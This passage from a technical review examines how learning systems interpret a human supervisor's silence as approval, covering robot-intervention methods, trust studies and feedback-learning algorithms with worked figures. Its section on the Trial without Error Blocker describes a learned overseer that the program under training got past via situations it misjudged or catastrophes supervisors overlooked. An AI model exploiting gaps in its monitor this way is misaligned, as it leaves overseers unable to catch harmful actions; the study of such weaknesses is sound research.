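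Sirius achieved success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods on two simulated tasks and 27% higher on two real ones. However, each task had only one operator, who watched constantly, and the person and robot together completed every task. A log of successful runs can contain clumsy moves but few serious errors that nobody noticed, so these results provide little evidence of how well Sirius would work with an inattentive operator.

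Liu and colleagues also tested how much of the uninterrupted record was worth keeping. They limited the memory to 500 runs, 15% of the total on one task and 30% on the other, and discarded the runs with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policy performed at least as well as one trained on every run, and training took half as long. Much of the uninterrupted record was evidently redundant. The other ways of choosing which runs to discard, including discarding those with the most interventions first, all produced worse policies than the full record did. If some runs were unwatched, discarding the runs with the fewest interventions would also help by removing them early, since they would contain no interventions.

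Copying the silent steps and correcting the rest only works if the supervisor can make the corrections. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, note that an untrained person may see that a robot is failing without being able to correct it. In their system, CEILing, each step is labeled +1 by default. The supervisor can correct the movement or press a button that labels steps 0 until they press it again. Training multiplies each step's loss by its label, so steps labeled 0 don't affect what the policy learns.

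The button lets people withdraw approval without taking control, but they have to press it in time. The robot acts 20 times a second, so if the supervisor looks away for five seconds while the robot is failing, 100 bad steps enter the training data labeled as approved.

### Turning the intervention into a reward

The methods so far fix in advance how long before an intervention the robot's behavior went wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) leaves that to reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The robot gets a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step.

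Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to the actions that led to it, reducing it a little at each step. If the penalty is −1 and each step back multiplies it by 0.95, an action that always leads to an intervention ten steps later has a value of about −0.60. That action is rated worse than one that leads to no intervention, but better than one taken just before an intervention. This method needs no window, and the supervisor's own actions don't have to be very good. A safety driver who slams on the brakes may be showing the car a poor way to drive, but the timing still indicates that something went wrong.

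RLIF gives an unnoticed error a reward of 0, the same as correct behaviour. With the packing supervisor's rates, bad placements receive an average of −0.90 and good ones −0.02, so the average reward still distinguishes them. But the averages hide errors the supervisor never notices. If the supervisor doesn't know that an item is fragile, packing it under a heavy jar always earns 0. Packing it properly earns slightly less, an average of −0.02, because of occasional false alarms.

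The simulated supervisor intervened on 95% of steps where the robot's action was clearly worse than its own and on 5% of other steps. Luo and colleagues compared it with a supervisor that intervened at random, so that whether it intervened was not evidence of the action's quality. A score of 100 matches a reference expert, and each score is averaged over supervisors of different skill.

| Simulated task | RLIF, informative timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
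|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 |

RLIF did much better when the timing of takeovers was informative. But it still scored 91 on hopping when the timing meant nothing, so a good score doesn't prove that the supervisor was paying attention. The robot could also learn from some initial data and from the actions taken during takeovers. With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate in 20 minutes and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many errors that person missed.

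Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, also object to EIL's hand-set window, and they warn that imitating an unreliable robot step by step can compound its errors. They nevertheless regard actions that draw no intervention as compatible with what the person wants. Their method, PVP4Real, trains the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the action it replaced towards −1. A silent step has no target of its own and takes its value from what the robot can do next:

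target value of a silent step = discount × value of the best next action

This method therefore doesn't treat an unnoticed error as approved outright, but an error that leads to a high-value state still gets a high value, and nothing in the log lowers it. Peng and colleagues used the method to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled one within 15 minutes.

### Training a replacement for the supervisor

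*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used the absence of human intervention to train an automated overseer as well as the program it oversaw. A person watched the program learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life in the first level of *Road Runner*. The log stored every action as blocked or not blocked. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to predict these labels from the screen and then took over the blocking, so the person could leave.

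An unblocked action in this scheme doesn't have to be good. Saunders and colleagues say the supervisor should tolerate poor play and block only actions that are unacceptable under any circumstances. Interpreting silence therefore requires a weaker and more plausible assumption about the action than it does in EIL or Sirius.

If the supervisor fails to block a catastrophic action, however, it becomes an example of an action to allow. If the supervisor usually blocks similar actions, the other examples will probably outweigh the mistake. If the supervisor never recognises that type of catastrophe, the Blocker learns to allow it and keeps doing so after the supervisor leaves. Testing the Blocker on held-out examples from the same log won't expose the problem, because they contain the same omissions.

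Saunders and colleagues set the threshold for blocking very low, accepting many needless blocks to avoid missing a catastrophe. A low threshold can catch an unlabelled catastrophe if it resembles a labelled one. They also took great care over the labels. Two of them supervised the first 4.5 hours of training themselves, watching every frame of a slowed-down game. The Blocker then prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, where the catastrophes were more varied, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Some deaths remained because the program being trained found situations that the Blocker misjudged. The program could also get past the Blocker through a type of catastrophe that the supervisor had overlooked.

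### Drafts that nobody edits

Writing assistants produce a similar record. The assistant drafts an email, the user changes what they don't like, and the changes show what they wanted. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) score each draft by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user inserts, deletes or replaces. A draft that the user leaves alone scores zero, and the assistant tries to keep the total score as low as possible.

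The CIPHER method keeps a written description of what the user seems to prefer in each situation, such as "bullet points" or "informal". For a new document, it looks up the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and follows the result. If the user then makes substantial edits, a language model writes a new description to explain them. If the user makes few edits or none, CIPHER treats the description it just used as correct and stores it.

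Gao and colleagues adopted this rule because a language model prompted to explain an absence of edits will output that the user has no preference, which is wrong if the draft was good because it followed the right description. But the rule also counts an unread draft as confirmation of the assistant's guess. Suppose the assistant wrongly guesses that a user wants a formal tone with friends, and the user sends the email without reading it properly. CIPHER stores "formal", looks it up for the next email to a friend and writes another formal draft. If the user sends that one unedited too, CIPHER will have two entries supporting the mistake.

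CIPHER had the lowest editing cost of the methods compared, but its user was simulated by GPT-4. Although the simulated user could misjudge a draft, it checked every one against a list of preferences before deciding whether to edit. Real users are less thorough, and they can miss errors even when they do check, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

Text has one advantage over a robot's movements in that the user can still edit a draft an hour later. A designer could wait for evidence that someone had opened and scrolled through the draft before counting it as satisfactory. That would exclude unopened drafts but not skimmed ones.

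### Who has to keep watching

The reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' paper who questioned the robot-car comparison also doubted that people could supervise as EIL requires. The expert doesn't have to label every step but does have to watch the robot throughout. The reviewer wrote that "humans cannot be constantly attentive to the current robot behavior", particularly where a second or two matters, and gave crashes of supervised self-driving cars as an example. EIL also assumes that the expert takes over instantly, and the reviewer expected this assumption to fail with real people, who are inconsistent and whose idea of good enough changes as the robot improves.

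Spencer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that human-controlled takeovers reduce the burden of staying alert, but conceded that "supervision still requires alertness" and promised a user study to measure how much. Their 2021 version repeats the concession but adds the racing-game simulation instead of the promised study. The simulation tests a supervisor who judges inconsistently, but not one who stops looking. *MILE* and similar methods that model when people intervene have to deal with inattention separately.

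The other methods have the same requirement. Liu and colleagues list constant monitoring as a limitation of Sirius and suggest adding automatic error detection. *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that human-in-the-loop systems still generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to intervene. It assigns those tasks to a second learning agent, with human takeover as a backup.

*ARMADA* (2025) uses automatic failure detection so that one person can supervise several robots. Over two rounds of further training, its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although its initial rate was higher. With such a detector, the absence of an intervention depends less on whether a person was watching and more on which failures the detector can recognise.

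*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) uses the record of human interventions to train both the robots' policy and the anomaly predictors that monitor the robots. An error that the operators overlook can therefore enter the training data both as behaviour for the robots to copy and as an example of normal operation for the predictors.

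## Modelling when a person decides to intervene

A designer can model the supervisor's decision to intervene instead of using a fixed labelling rule, which treats silence the same way whether the stop button was under the supervisor's hand or across the room. The designer estimates how likely the supervisor was to intervene in each situation, then trains the system so that the model predicts the interventions and silences in the log. Silence is then stronger evidence of approval in situations where an intervention was more likely under the model.

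Korkmaz and Bıyık introduced a method of this kind in *MILE* (model-based intervention learning, 2025). In their example, a household robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Someone watching who expects the robot to knock the jar over is likely to step in if it is glass, but less likely to if it is plastic, because a fall would do little harm.

### An effort threshold

In the model, a person intervenes when their own action looks better than what they expect the robot to do, by more than the effort of intervening:

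P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort cost, and a higher value means a better action (EIL's Q was a cost, so lower was better). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −2 becomes 2%). The formula is a probit model. Its S-shaped curve is close to the two-option likelihood for the off switch, and c plays the same role as the effort that the earlier model subtracted from the reward for pushing. The method calculates the overall probability for a situation by averaging the formula over the actions the person might take, weighting them as the reward-rational model does with β at 1.

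The new element is the person's expectation. A supervisor usually has to decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next movement, so the formula uses their mental model of the robot, not the action the robot actually takes. Not intervening is therefore evidence that the supervisor expected something tolerable. It is evidence about the action itself only if they predicted the robot correctly. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people do, and list this assumption as a limitation.

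People's expectations of a robot can change how often they intervene, even when its performance stays the same. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot clear bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table while a person decided whether to take over each move. Moving the glass earned 3 points, breaking it lost 9, and taking over scored 0. To maximise points, a person should leave the glass to the robot only if they think it has at least a 75% chance of succeeding. Dropping a bottle lost no points, so leaving a bottle to the robot is no evidence of trust. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 beside a real arm, the robot always succeeded, but people intervened less when it moved the bottles first to build trust than when it started with the glass.

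### How silence weakens as intervening gets harder

The packing supervisor stopped 90% of unacceptable placements and 2% of acceptable ones. The probit formula gives those rates if c is 2.05 and the supervisor's own placement is worth 3.33 more than the arm's when the arm is about to make a mistake, and the same otherwise. Suppose the same supervisor, with the same standards, works at three stations. The first has a stop button under their hand (c = 1), the second is the original station (c = 2.05), and the third requires them to walk over to the arm (c = 4). As before, 20% of placements are unacceptable.

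| | c = 1 | c = 2.05 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable placements stopped (d) | 99% | 90% | 25% |
| Acceptable placements stopped (f) | 16% | 2% | 0.003% |
| Chance of an error after silence | 0.3% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Chance of an error after an intervention | 61% | 92% | over 99.9% |

When intervening is easy, silence is strong evidence that a placement is good, and an intervention is fairly weak evidence that it is bad, because the supervisor stops the arm even for minor problems. When intervening is hard, the reverse is true. At c = 6, the supervisor would stop fewer than one bad placement in 200, so silence would leave the chance of an error at 20%, where it started.

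A designer who sets c too low will therefore infer approval that nobody gave. If the supervisor has to walk over but the designer models the original station, the estimated chance of an error after silence will be 2.5% when the true chance is 16%.

### Training on the decision

The robot doesn't have the values in the formula, so Korkmaz and Bıyık remove them by assuming that the person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value). The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. If the person would pick one action 60% of the time and another 3% of the time, the first action's value is higher by ln(0.60 / 0.03), or about 3.0.

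This lets the method work with two neural networks and no reward function. One is the policy, which stands in for the person's own choice of action and will eventually control the robot. The other is the mental model, which represents what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both to reduce the sum of two losses:

total loss = 0.5 × intervention loss + 0.5 × policy loss

The intervention loss measures, at every step, how badly the model predicted whether the person would intervene. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. If the model assigned a 30% chance to an intervention, the loss is 0.36 if the person does not intervene and 1.20 if they do. The policy loss covers only the steps where the person took over, and it falls as the policy assigns more probability to what the person did.

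A silent step where the model already predicted silence has a loss near zero and little effect on training. If the model predicted an intervention and none came, training narrows the gap between the two actions, either by making the policy more favourable to what the robot was expected to do or by changing the mental model. An unnoticed error can therefore still train the policy to treat the error as acceptable, though less directly than in a method that copies every silent action. A high c weakens this effect because the model then predicts silence after many errors.

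### How well the method worked

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of training, it had the best result on all four, tying with RLIF on the peg and with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the lander. When trained for 20 short rounds on the drawer and the peg, it matched the simulated supervisor's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it. When also given expert demonstrations of the drawer task, the imitation methods became competitive but levelled off at around the supervisor's success rate.

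The simulated supervisor used the same probit formula to decide when to intervene, so these tests show that the method works when people's behaviour fits that formula. A real person then supervised a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The initial policy couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods improved little.

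Ten people later supervised the same arm, which directly tested the intervention model. The model predicted their interventions better than a plain neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention, which would have been right 60 to 70% of the time.

The researchers didn't measure anyone's effort. They set c and the spread of the normal distribution by hand for each task, and in simulation they tuned c to keep interventions below 30%. For the real arm they used c = 70 and a spread of 100. With those settings, the modelled probability that a person intervenes when their own action looks no better than the robot's is Φ(−0.7), or 24%. With the lunar lander settings, it is about 0.1%. In practice, c is chosen to give a plausible rate of intervention, and many things besides effort affect that rate.

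### Single actions and stalled progress

The probit model assumes that a person's decision to intervene depends only on the current situation, and RLIF's simulated supervisor also reacted to one action at a time. In *Q-OIL* (2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues compared this assumption with how real people behaved. Eight people familiar with operating robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, in 24 runs with about 200,000 recorded steps.

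To judge the arm's actions independently of the supervisors, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task until it performed well, then used it to estimate the value of each action in each situation. They divided the value of the arm's action by the value of the best available one. If people react to bad actions, this ratio should be lower where they intervened, but it was nearly identical whether or not they did.

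Progress, measured as the value of the current situation minus its value k steps earlier, separated the two cases much better. People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or fallen, when progress was close to zero or negative. For every participant and every task, progress was lower before takeovers than at other times.

Part of this result comes from how the values are calculated, since they shrink by a fixed factor for each extra step the task will take. If that factor is 0.99, an action that wastes one step keeps 99% of the best action's value, so almost no single action looks bad. Wasting 30 steps in a row leaves the value 26% lower than it could have been. The result is also weak evidence about single mistakes that can't be undone, such as dropping a glass jar, because an arm that fumbles a pick-and-place task can usually try again.

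The participants' instructions may also explain some of the pattern. The researchers say participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making insufficient progress, and people told to look for slow progress will tend to react to it. But software users behave similarly. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web-browsing agent over 400 tasks. The users stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck or kept repeating itself.

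The arm data raise a second problem for the probit model, which assumes that people intervene because they have a better action in mind. The person's action had a higher reference value than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. People may still have believed that their action was better, and the decision rule requires only that belief. But the training also assumes that their choices follow the true values, apart from some noise.

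### A rule based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the single-step comparison with a rule that has two probabilities:

P(intervene) = p(stalled) if value now − value k steps ago < δ, and p(moving) otherwise

The threshold δ defines a stall. The researchers set the two probabilities from the rates in their data and searched for the best δ and k, trying windows of up to 32 steps. They used one setting for all tasks and participants, then tested how well the rule predicted interventions in held-out data. In the table below, precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

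| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress rule | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Single-action rule | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guesses at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress rule was the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is about 0.27. The best language model that Guo and colleagues tested on web tasks had a similar F1 score of 0.30. That model's overall accuracy was 85.3%, the same as it would have scored by always predicting no intervention.

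Silence at one step is also weak evidence that the robot isn't stalled. These figures imply that people intervened at about 8.4% of the held-back steps and that the rule classed about 29% of steps as stalled. People intervened at 17.5% of the stalled steps and about 4.6% of the others, so silence at one step lowers the probability that the robot is stalled only from about 29% to 26%. Silence is even weaker evidence about the latest action, because the rule classes a step using the whole window, not that action alone.

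A designer also can't make up for this by counting many silent steps. With a window of 30 steps, two neighbouring steps share almost all of their history, so the second silence adds little evidence to the first. It makes more sense to treat a silent stretch as one piece of evidence that the robot seemed to be making progress. The same reasoning applies to the designer in the off-switch example who counted ten log entries as ten decisions.

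### Using the rule as a stand-in for people

Teegavarapu and colleagues built the rule mainly so that researchers could test learning methods without recruiting supervisors each time. They had four people supervise six methods on two tasks, for 48 runs, and ranked the methods by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The one that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking as the people (a rank correlation of 1.0), while the rankings from the single-action and random supervisors matched less closely. The single-action supervisor, for instance, favoured HG-DAgger.

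Two unrelated rankings of six methods would match exactly about once in 720 tries, so the agreement probably isn't luck. But it comes from only four people and two tasks, and a small change in one method's success rate could have made the rankings differ. The rankings could also match even if the simulated supervisor intervened at different moments than a person would and the methods reached different success rates. The match is therefore better evidence for using the rule to choose between learning methods than for using it to interpret a person's failure to intervene at a particular moment.

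### Waiting for the robot to recover

The progress rule describes when people step in without explaining why they wait. One explanation comes from research on parents, which Teegavarapu and colleagues cite in support of their rule. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over* (2025), modelled a parent watching a child struggle with a task. The parent starts with a belief about the child's chance of succeeding at each attempt and lowers it after every failure. Waiting has a cost, but a child who succeeds alone gains more than one whose parent finishes the job. The parent takes over when

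chance of success at next attempt × extra value of succeeding alone < cost of waiting

Suppose a packing supervisor thinks this way about a jammed arm. The arm freeing itself is worth 10 more than a takeover, and each second of waiting subtracts 1, so the supervisor takes over once the chance of recovery falls below 10%. A supervisor whose belief is equivalent to having seen one recovery in five attempts starts at 20% and takes over after six more failures. One whose belief is equivalent to two recoveries in ten also starts at 20%, but holds that belief more firmly and takes over after 11. Until then, both watch the arm fail in silence because they think recovery is still likely enough to justify waiting.

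Shachnai and colleagues compared their model with the behaviour of 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on unfamiliar hockey gear. Parents took over more when they thought the child was less capable and when the step was harder, and less when they had read that dressing teaches useful skills. Robot supervisors may care much less about letting the robot learn by itself, but like the parents, they could still tend to wait while success seems likely.

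Robot operators seem to wait longer before intervening as they gain experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore tunnels, and novices intervened earlier than intermediate or experienced operators. One intermediate operator waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck because it sometimes recovered on its own after that long. A rule that infers approval when nobody intervenes within a set time, and uses the same time for everyone, will mistake some of this patience for satisfaction with the robot.

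People also wait without meaning to. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that drivers' response times after a steering failure depended on how severe the failure was and how much else they had to think about. A system may therefore need to wait longer before inferring approval when its supervisor is busy than when the supervisor is idle.

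In another scenario in the tunnel study, the robot kept moving but mistakenly took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it. The progress rule would probably class that detour as a stall, because it relies on a reference policy that identifies real progress. But supervisors can react only to the progress they see, so they may stay silent whether an arm is moving smoothly towards the wrong box or the right one.

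### What happens to inattention in these models

Neither model has a separate term for a supervisor who isn't watching. If the log comes from such a supervisor, other parts of the model have to account for the missing interventions.

In the probit model, the effort cost c can stand in for some other causes of silence, such as inattention. Suppose the packing supervisor (c = 2.05) watches only half the time and so stops 45% of the unacceptable placements instead of 90%. A designer who fits c to that rate will get 3.46, as if the supervisor were always watching but found intervening harder. The fitted model gives the right intervention rate for ordinary errors, where the gap in value is 3.33, but not for much worse errors with a gap of, say, 8. The supervisor still misses half of those, because they happen while the supervisor is looking away. The fitted model predicts that the supervisor would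 miss only about three in a million, so a designer who relied on it would treat silence as near-proof that no serious error occurred.

Widening the normal distribution doesn't solve this because, as with lowering β, the model would then predict that people stop good placements more often than they do.

The progress rule works better on average because its two probabilities are observed rates. If the supervisors had watched half as often, both rates would have halved, and silence would have lowered the chance of a stall from 29% to 28% instead of to 26%. That is correct if attention is constant, but if one supervisor watches closely and another hardly looks, using the same two rates for both will understate the evidence from the first one's silence and overstate the evidence from the second one's.

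Researchers who study perception face the same problem, because people in their experiments sometimes blink or lose concentration. In an example from Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I*, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials and misses one easy stimulus at the end. If the fitted curve has to rise to 100%, that lapse cuts its estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the curve can level off slightly below 100%, the estimate is 1.062 even with the lapse. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* gives the formula for a cumulative normal curve with lapse rates. Adding an upper limit below 100% to the probit model would allow for a supervisor who sometimes misses even the worst errors.

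Estimating that limit is easier in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows how strong each stimulus was. A supervision log doesn't record how bad each action was, and some logs contain no interventions. Guo and colleagues found a group of "hands-off" users who let the web agent finish its tasks without stepping in, and left them out of training because there were no interventions to predict. For these users, any sufficiently high c fits the log, whether they were satisfied with the agent or never looked at what it was doing.

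## Reading silence from trainers who reward and punish

In the models so far, silence conveys varying degrees of approval but never disapproval. That makes sense for a supervisor who can respond only by stepping in. A trainer, who gives reward or punishment rather than taking control, can also approve openly. If a trainer praises good placements and ignores bad ones, silence after a placement probably means it was bad.

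Dog trainers often give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish bad behaviour. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) calls this a reward-focused strategy. A punishment-focused trainer punishes bad behaviour but rarely rewards good behaviour, and approves by staying silent. A balanced trainer usually responds to good and bad actions alike, and an inactive one rarely responds to either.

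### Two withholding probabilities

In the model, the trainer judges whether an action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then withholds the reward with probability μ+ after an action they judge correct, and withholds the punishment with probability μ− after one they judge incorrect.

Silence after a correct action can therefore arise in two ways. The trainer may judge it correctly and withhold the reward, or misjudge it and withhold the punishment. Adding the two gives the first line below, and the same reasoning for an incorrect action gives the second:

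P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

The difference between them is (1 − 2ε)(μ+ − μ−). If the two withholding probabilities are equal, the difference is zero and silence carries no information, however often it occurs. If they differ and the trainer judges correctly more than half the time, silence is evidence of whichever kind of action the trainer more often leaves without a response.

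Suppose the packing arm has a trainer with an ε of 0.05, and 20% of its placements are unacceptable, as before.

| Trainer | μ+ | μ− | Silence after a good placement | Silence after a bad placement | Chance of an error after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 61% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 4% |
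| Inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 20% |

The original packing supervisor also fits this model. They never give rewards, so μ+ is 1, and setting μ− to 0.08 and ε to 0.022 reproduces their 90% detection and 2% false-alarm probabilities. Counting silence as approval amounts to assuming a punishment-focused trainer.

### Using known habits and inferring unknown ones

Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on the model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) must be given the trainer's habits in advance. For each situation, it stores the probability that each action is the right one, starting with equal probabilities. Each time the trainer responds or stays silent, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. When the situation comes up again, it takes the most probable action.

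Suppose a virtual dog can run in four directions, one of which is correct. It runs left, and the trainer does nothing. With the values in the table, the probability that left is correct falls from 25% to 5% if the trainer is reward-focused, rises to 67% if the trainer is punishment-focused, and stays at 25% if the trainer is balanced.

I-SABL (inferring SABL) works out the habits during training. Once rewards and punishments have shown which action is right in some situations, the silences in those situations reveal what the trainer tends to withhold. The difficulty is that the algorithm needs the right actions to estimate the habits, and the habits to find the right actions. It uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between the two. Starting from a guessed policy, it considers every combination of μ+ and μ− between 0 and 1 and weights each by how well it would explain the whole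 record if the guess were right. It then picks the action in each situation with the highest score:

score = ln((1 − ε) / ε) × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

The counts are for that action in that situation. β is the weighted average of log(P(silence | correct) / P(silence | incorrect)) over all the combinations. The algorithm repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

When ε is 0.05, each reward adds 2.9 to an action's score and each punishment subtracts 2.9. If we were certain from the record that the trainer had the reward-focused values in the table, β would be −1.8, so a silence would count against an action about 60% as much as a punishment. For a trainer known to be punishment-focused, β would be +1.8.

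I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret a trainer's silence. A record of silence alone fits two cases equally well: a punishment-focused trainer watching a perfect agent, and a reward-focused trainer watching an agent that gets everything wrong.

### What trainers did in practice

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online with a virtual dog that had to chase rats from a field. Every two seconds a rat approached from one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they decided when to stop training. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, added studies with paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers classified each training session by whether the person had responded to more than half of the correct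 actions and more than half of the incorrect ones.

*Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015) used the same classification for a longer task, in which thirty paid workers taught a virtual dog to follow household commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room".

| Share of sessions | Rat chasing, volunteers | Rat chasing, paid workers | Household commands, paid workers |
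|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 41% | 86% | 2% |
| Reward-focused | 55% | 11% | 4% |
| Punishment-focused | 3% | 1% | 14% |
| Inactive | 1% | 2% | 81% |

Treating silence as approval would have been correct in 3% of the volunteers' sessions and the opposite of what the trainer meant in 55%. Many of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, which probably explains why they relied so heavily on rewards. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference to the paid workers' habits. In the household task, the dog often did the right thing without any feedback, so people mostly let it continue. A designer therefore can't assume that habits observed in one group or task will hold in another.

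In the first volunteer study, 71 people trained at least one dog. SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as a numerical score. This version of SABL assumed that trainers were equally likely to withhold feedback after a right action as after a wrong one, so it ignored silence. Its advantage came from treating rewards and punishments as evidence about which action was right.

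The second study, in which 26 people trained at least one dog, does show the value of interpreting silence, because it compared that version of SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two did not differ significantly in how quickly they got half or three-quarters of the task right, probably because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence.

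Experiments with simulated trainers showed more clearly how much feedback this saves. In a grid world with 192 possible tasks, the algorithms needed the following average numbers of rewards and punishments to identify the right task.

| Simulated trainer | Silence ignored | Habits inferred (I-SABL) | Correct habits supplied | Opposite habits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 71 | 54 | 51 | Usually failed |
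| Punishment-focused | 37 | 15 | 11 | Usually failed |

I-SABL needed 60% less feedback from the punishment-focused trainer. It needed 24% less from the reward-focused trainer, a difference within the margin of error, although the number of steps fell from 153 to 69. These trainers followed the model exactly, so savings with real people may be smaller. The last column matters most to a designer who has to guess what silence means, because interpreting silence the wrong way round usually prevented learning, while ignoring it slowed learning down.

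### Telling teachers what silence will mean

A designer could avoid guessing what silence means by telling trainers how the system will interpret it. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried this with 26 people who evaluated videos of the game *Pac-Man*. After each move, they could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". On average, they were silent 30% of the time.

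The learner used policy shaping, a method that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced, which treats feedback as a label on the action. If Δ is the number of positive evaluations of an action minus the number of negative ones, and C is the chance that any one evaluation is right, then

P(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7, so one positive evaluation gives a probability of 70% and two give 84%. The learner multiplies this probability by its own preference for the action, which it learns from playing the game, and rescales the results. If it ignores silence, a move without feedback stays at 50%. If it counts silence as good, it treats the move as though the teacher had pressed "correct".

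Everyone first evaluated two videos without any explanation of silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake, and that they could stay silent when it played reasonably well. They told the other half that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then evaluated mirror images of the same videos, so the moves were equivalent but looked new. The scores below are averages over 1,000 games of learning.

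| | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| No explanation of silence | 462 | 413 |
| "Silence means no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| "Silence means could do better" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval removed most of the benefit of having a teacher on the second board. Some loss would be expected if the learner ignored silence in this comparison, because the instruction let people approve by staying silent instead of pressing a key. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the other group also evaluated the videos a second time and its scores barely fell.

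The researchers also varied how the learner interpreted silence. With the evaluations that people gave before any explanation, counting silence as good worked best. Even for people who had been told that silence would mean "could do better", it worked better than counting silence as bad.

The videos may explain this result, which would make it weaker support for treating silence as approval than it appears. They showed better play than random moves would produce, and Cederborg and colleagues found that labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". A learner that counts silence as good may therefore have gained just by copying competent play. To show that silence itself was informative, an experiment would need videos with a more even mix of good and bad moves.

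### Trainers with flexible standards

SABL assumes that each situation has one right action and that trainers consider all the others equally wrong. Cederborg and colleagues' participants were more flexible. Before they received any explanation of silence, their evaluations led to better scores than those of a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy and marked down any departure from it.

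He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, allow for degrees of error. In their model, as an action gets further from the best one, the chance of reward falls along a bell curve and the chance of punishment rises. The trainer stays silent the rest of the time. Suppose someone rewards their ideal light level 90% of the time and punishes a completely wrong one 30% of the time. They are then silent 10% of the time at the ideal level and 70% of the time at the completely wrong one. At a level where the bell curve has fallen to half its height, they are silent 40% of the time, so silence is also some evidence of how far off the action was.

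In a test of the method, 40 people taught a lamp their preferred brightness for three activities. The method needed 6.0 steps per activity, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL and 7.9 when people chose the level themselves. The interface had a button for "no feedback", so the method could distinguish deliberate silence from a failure to respond, a distinction that most supervision logs don't record.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, make a similar change to SABL. In their version, the probability that the trainer judges an action correct rises smoothly with how much better the action is than the average available action. Silence still carries no information when the two withholding probabilities are equal.

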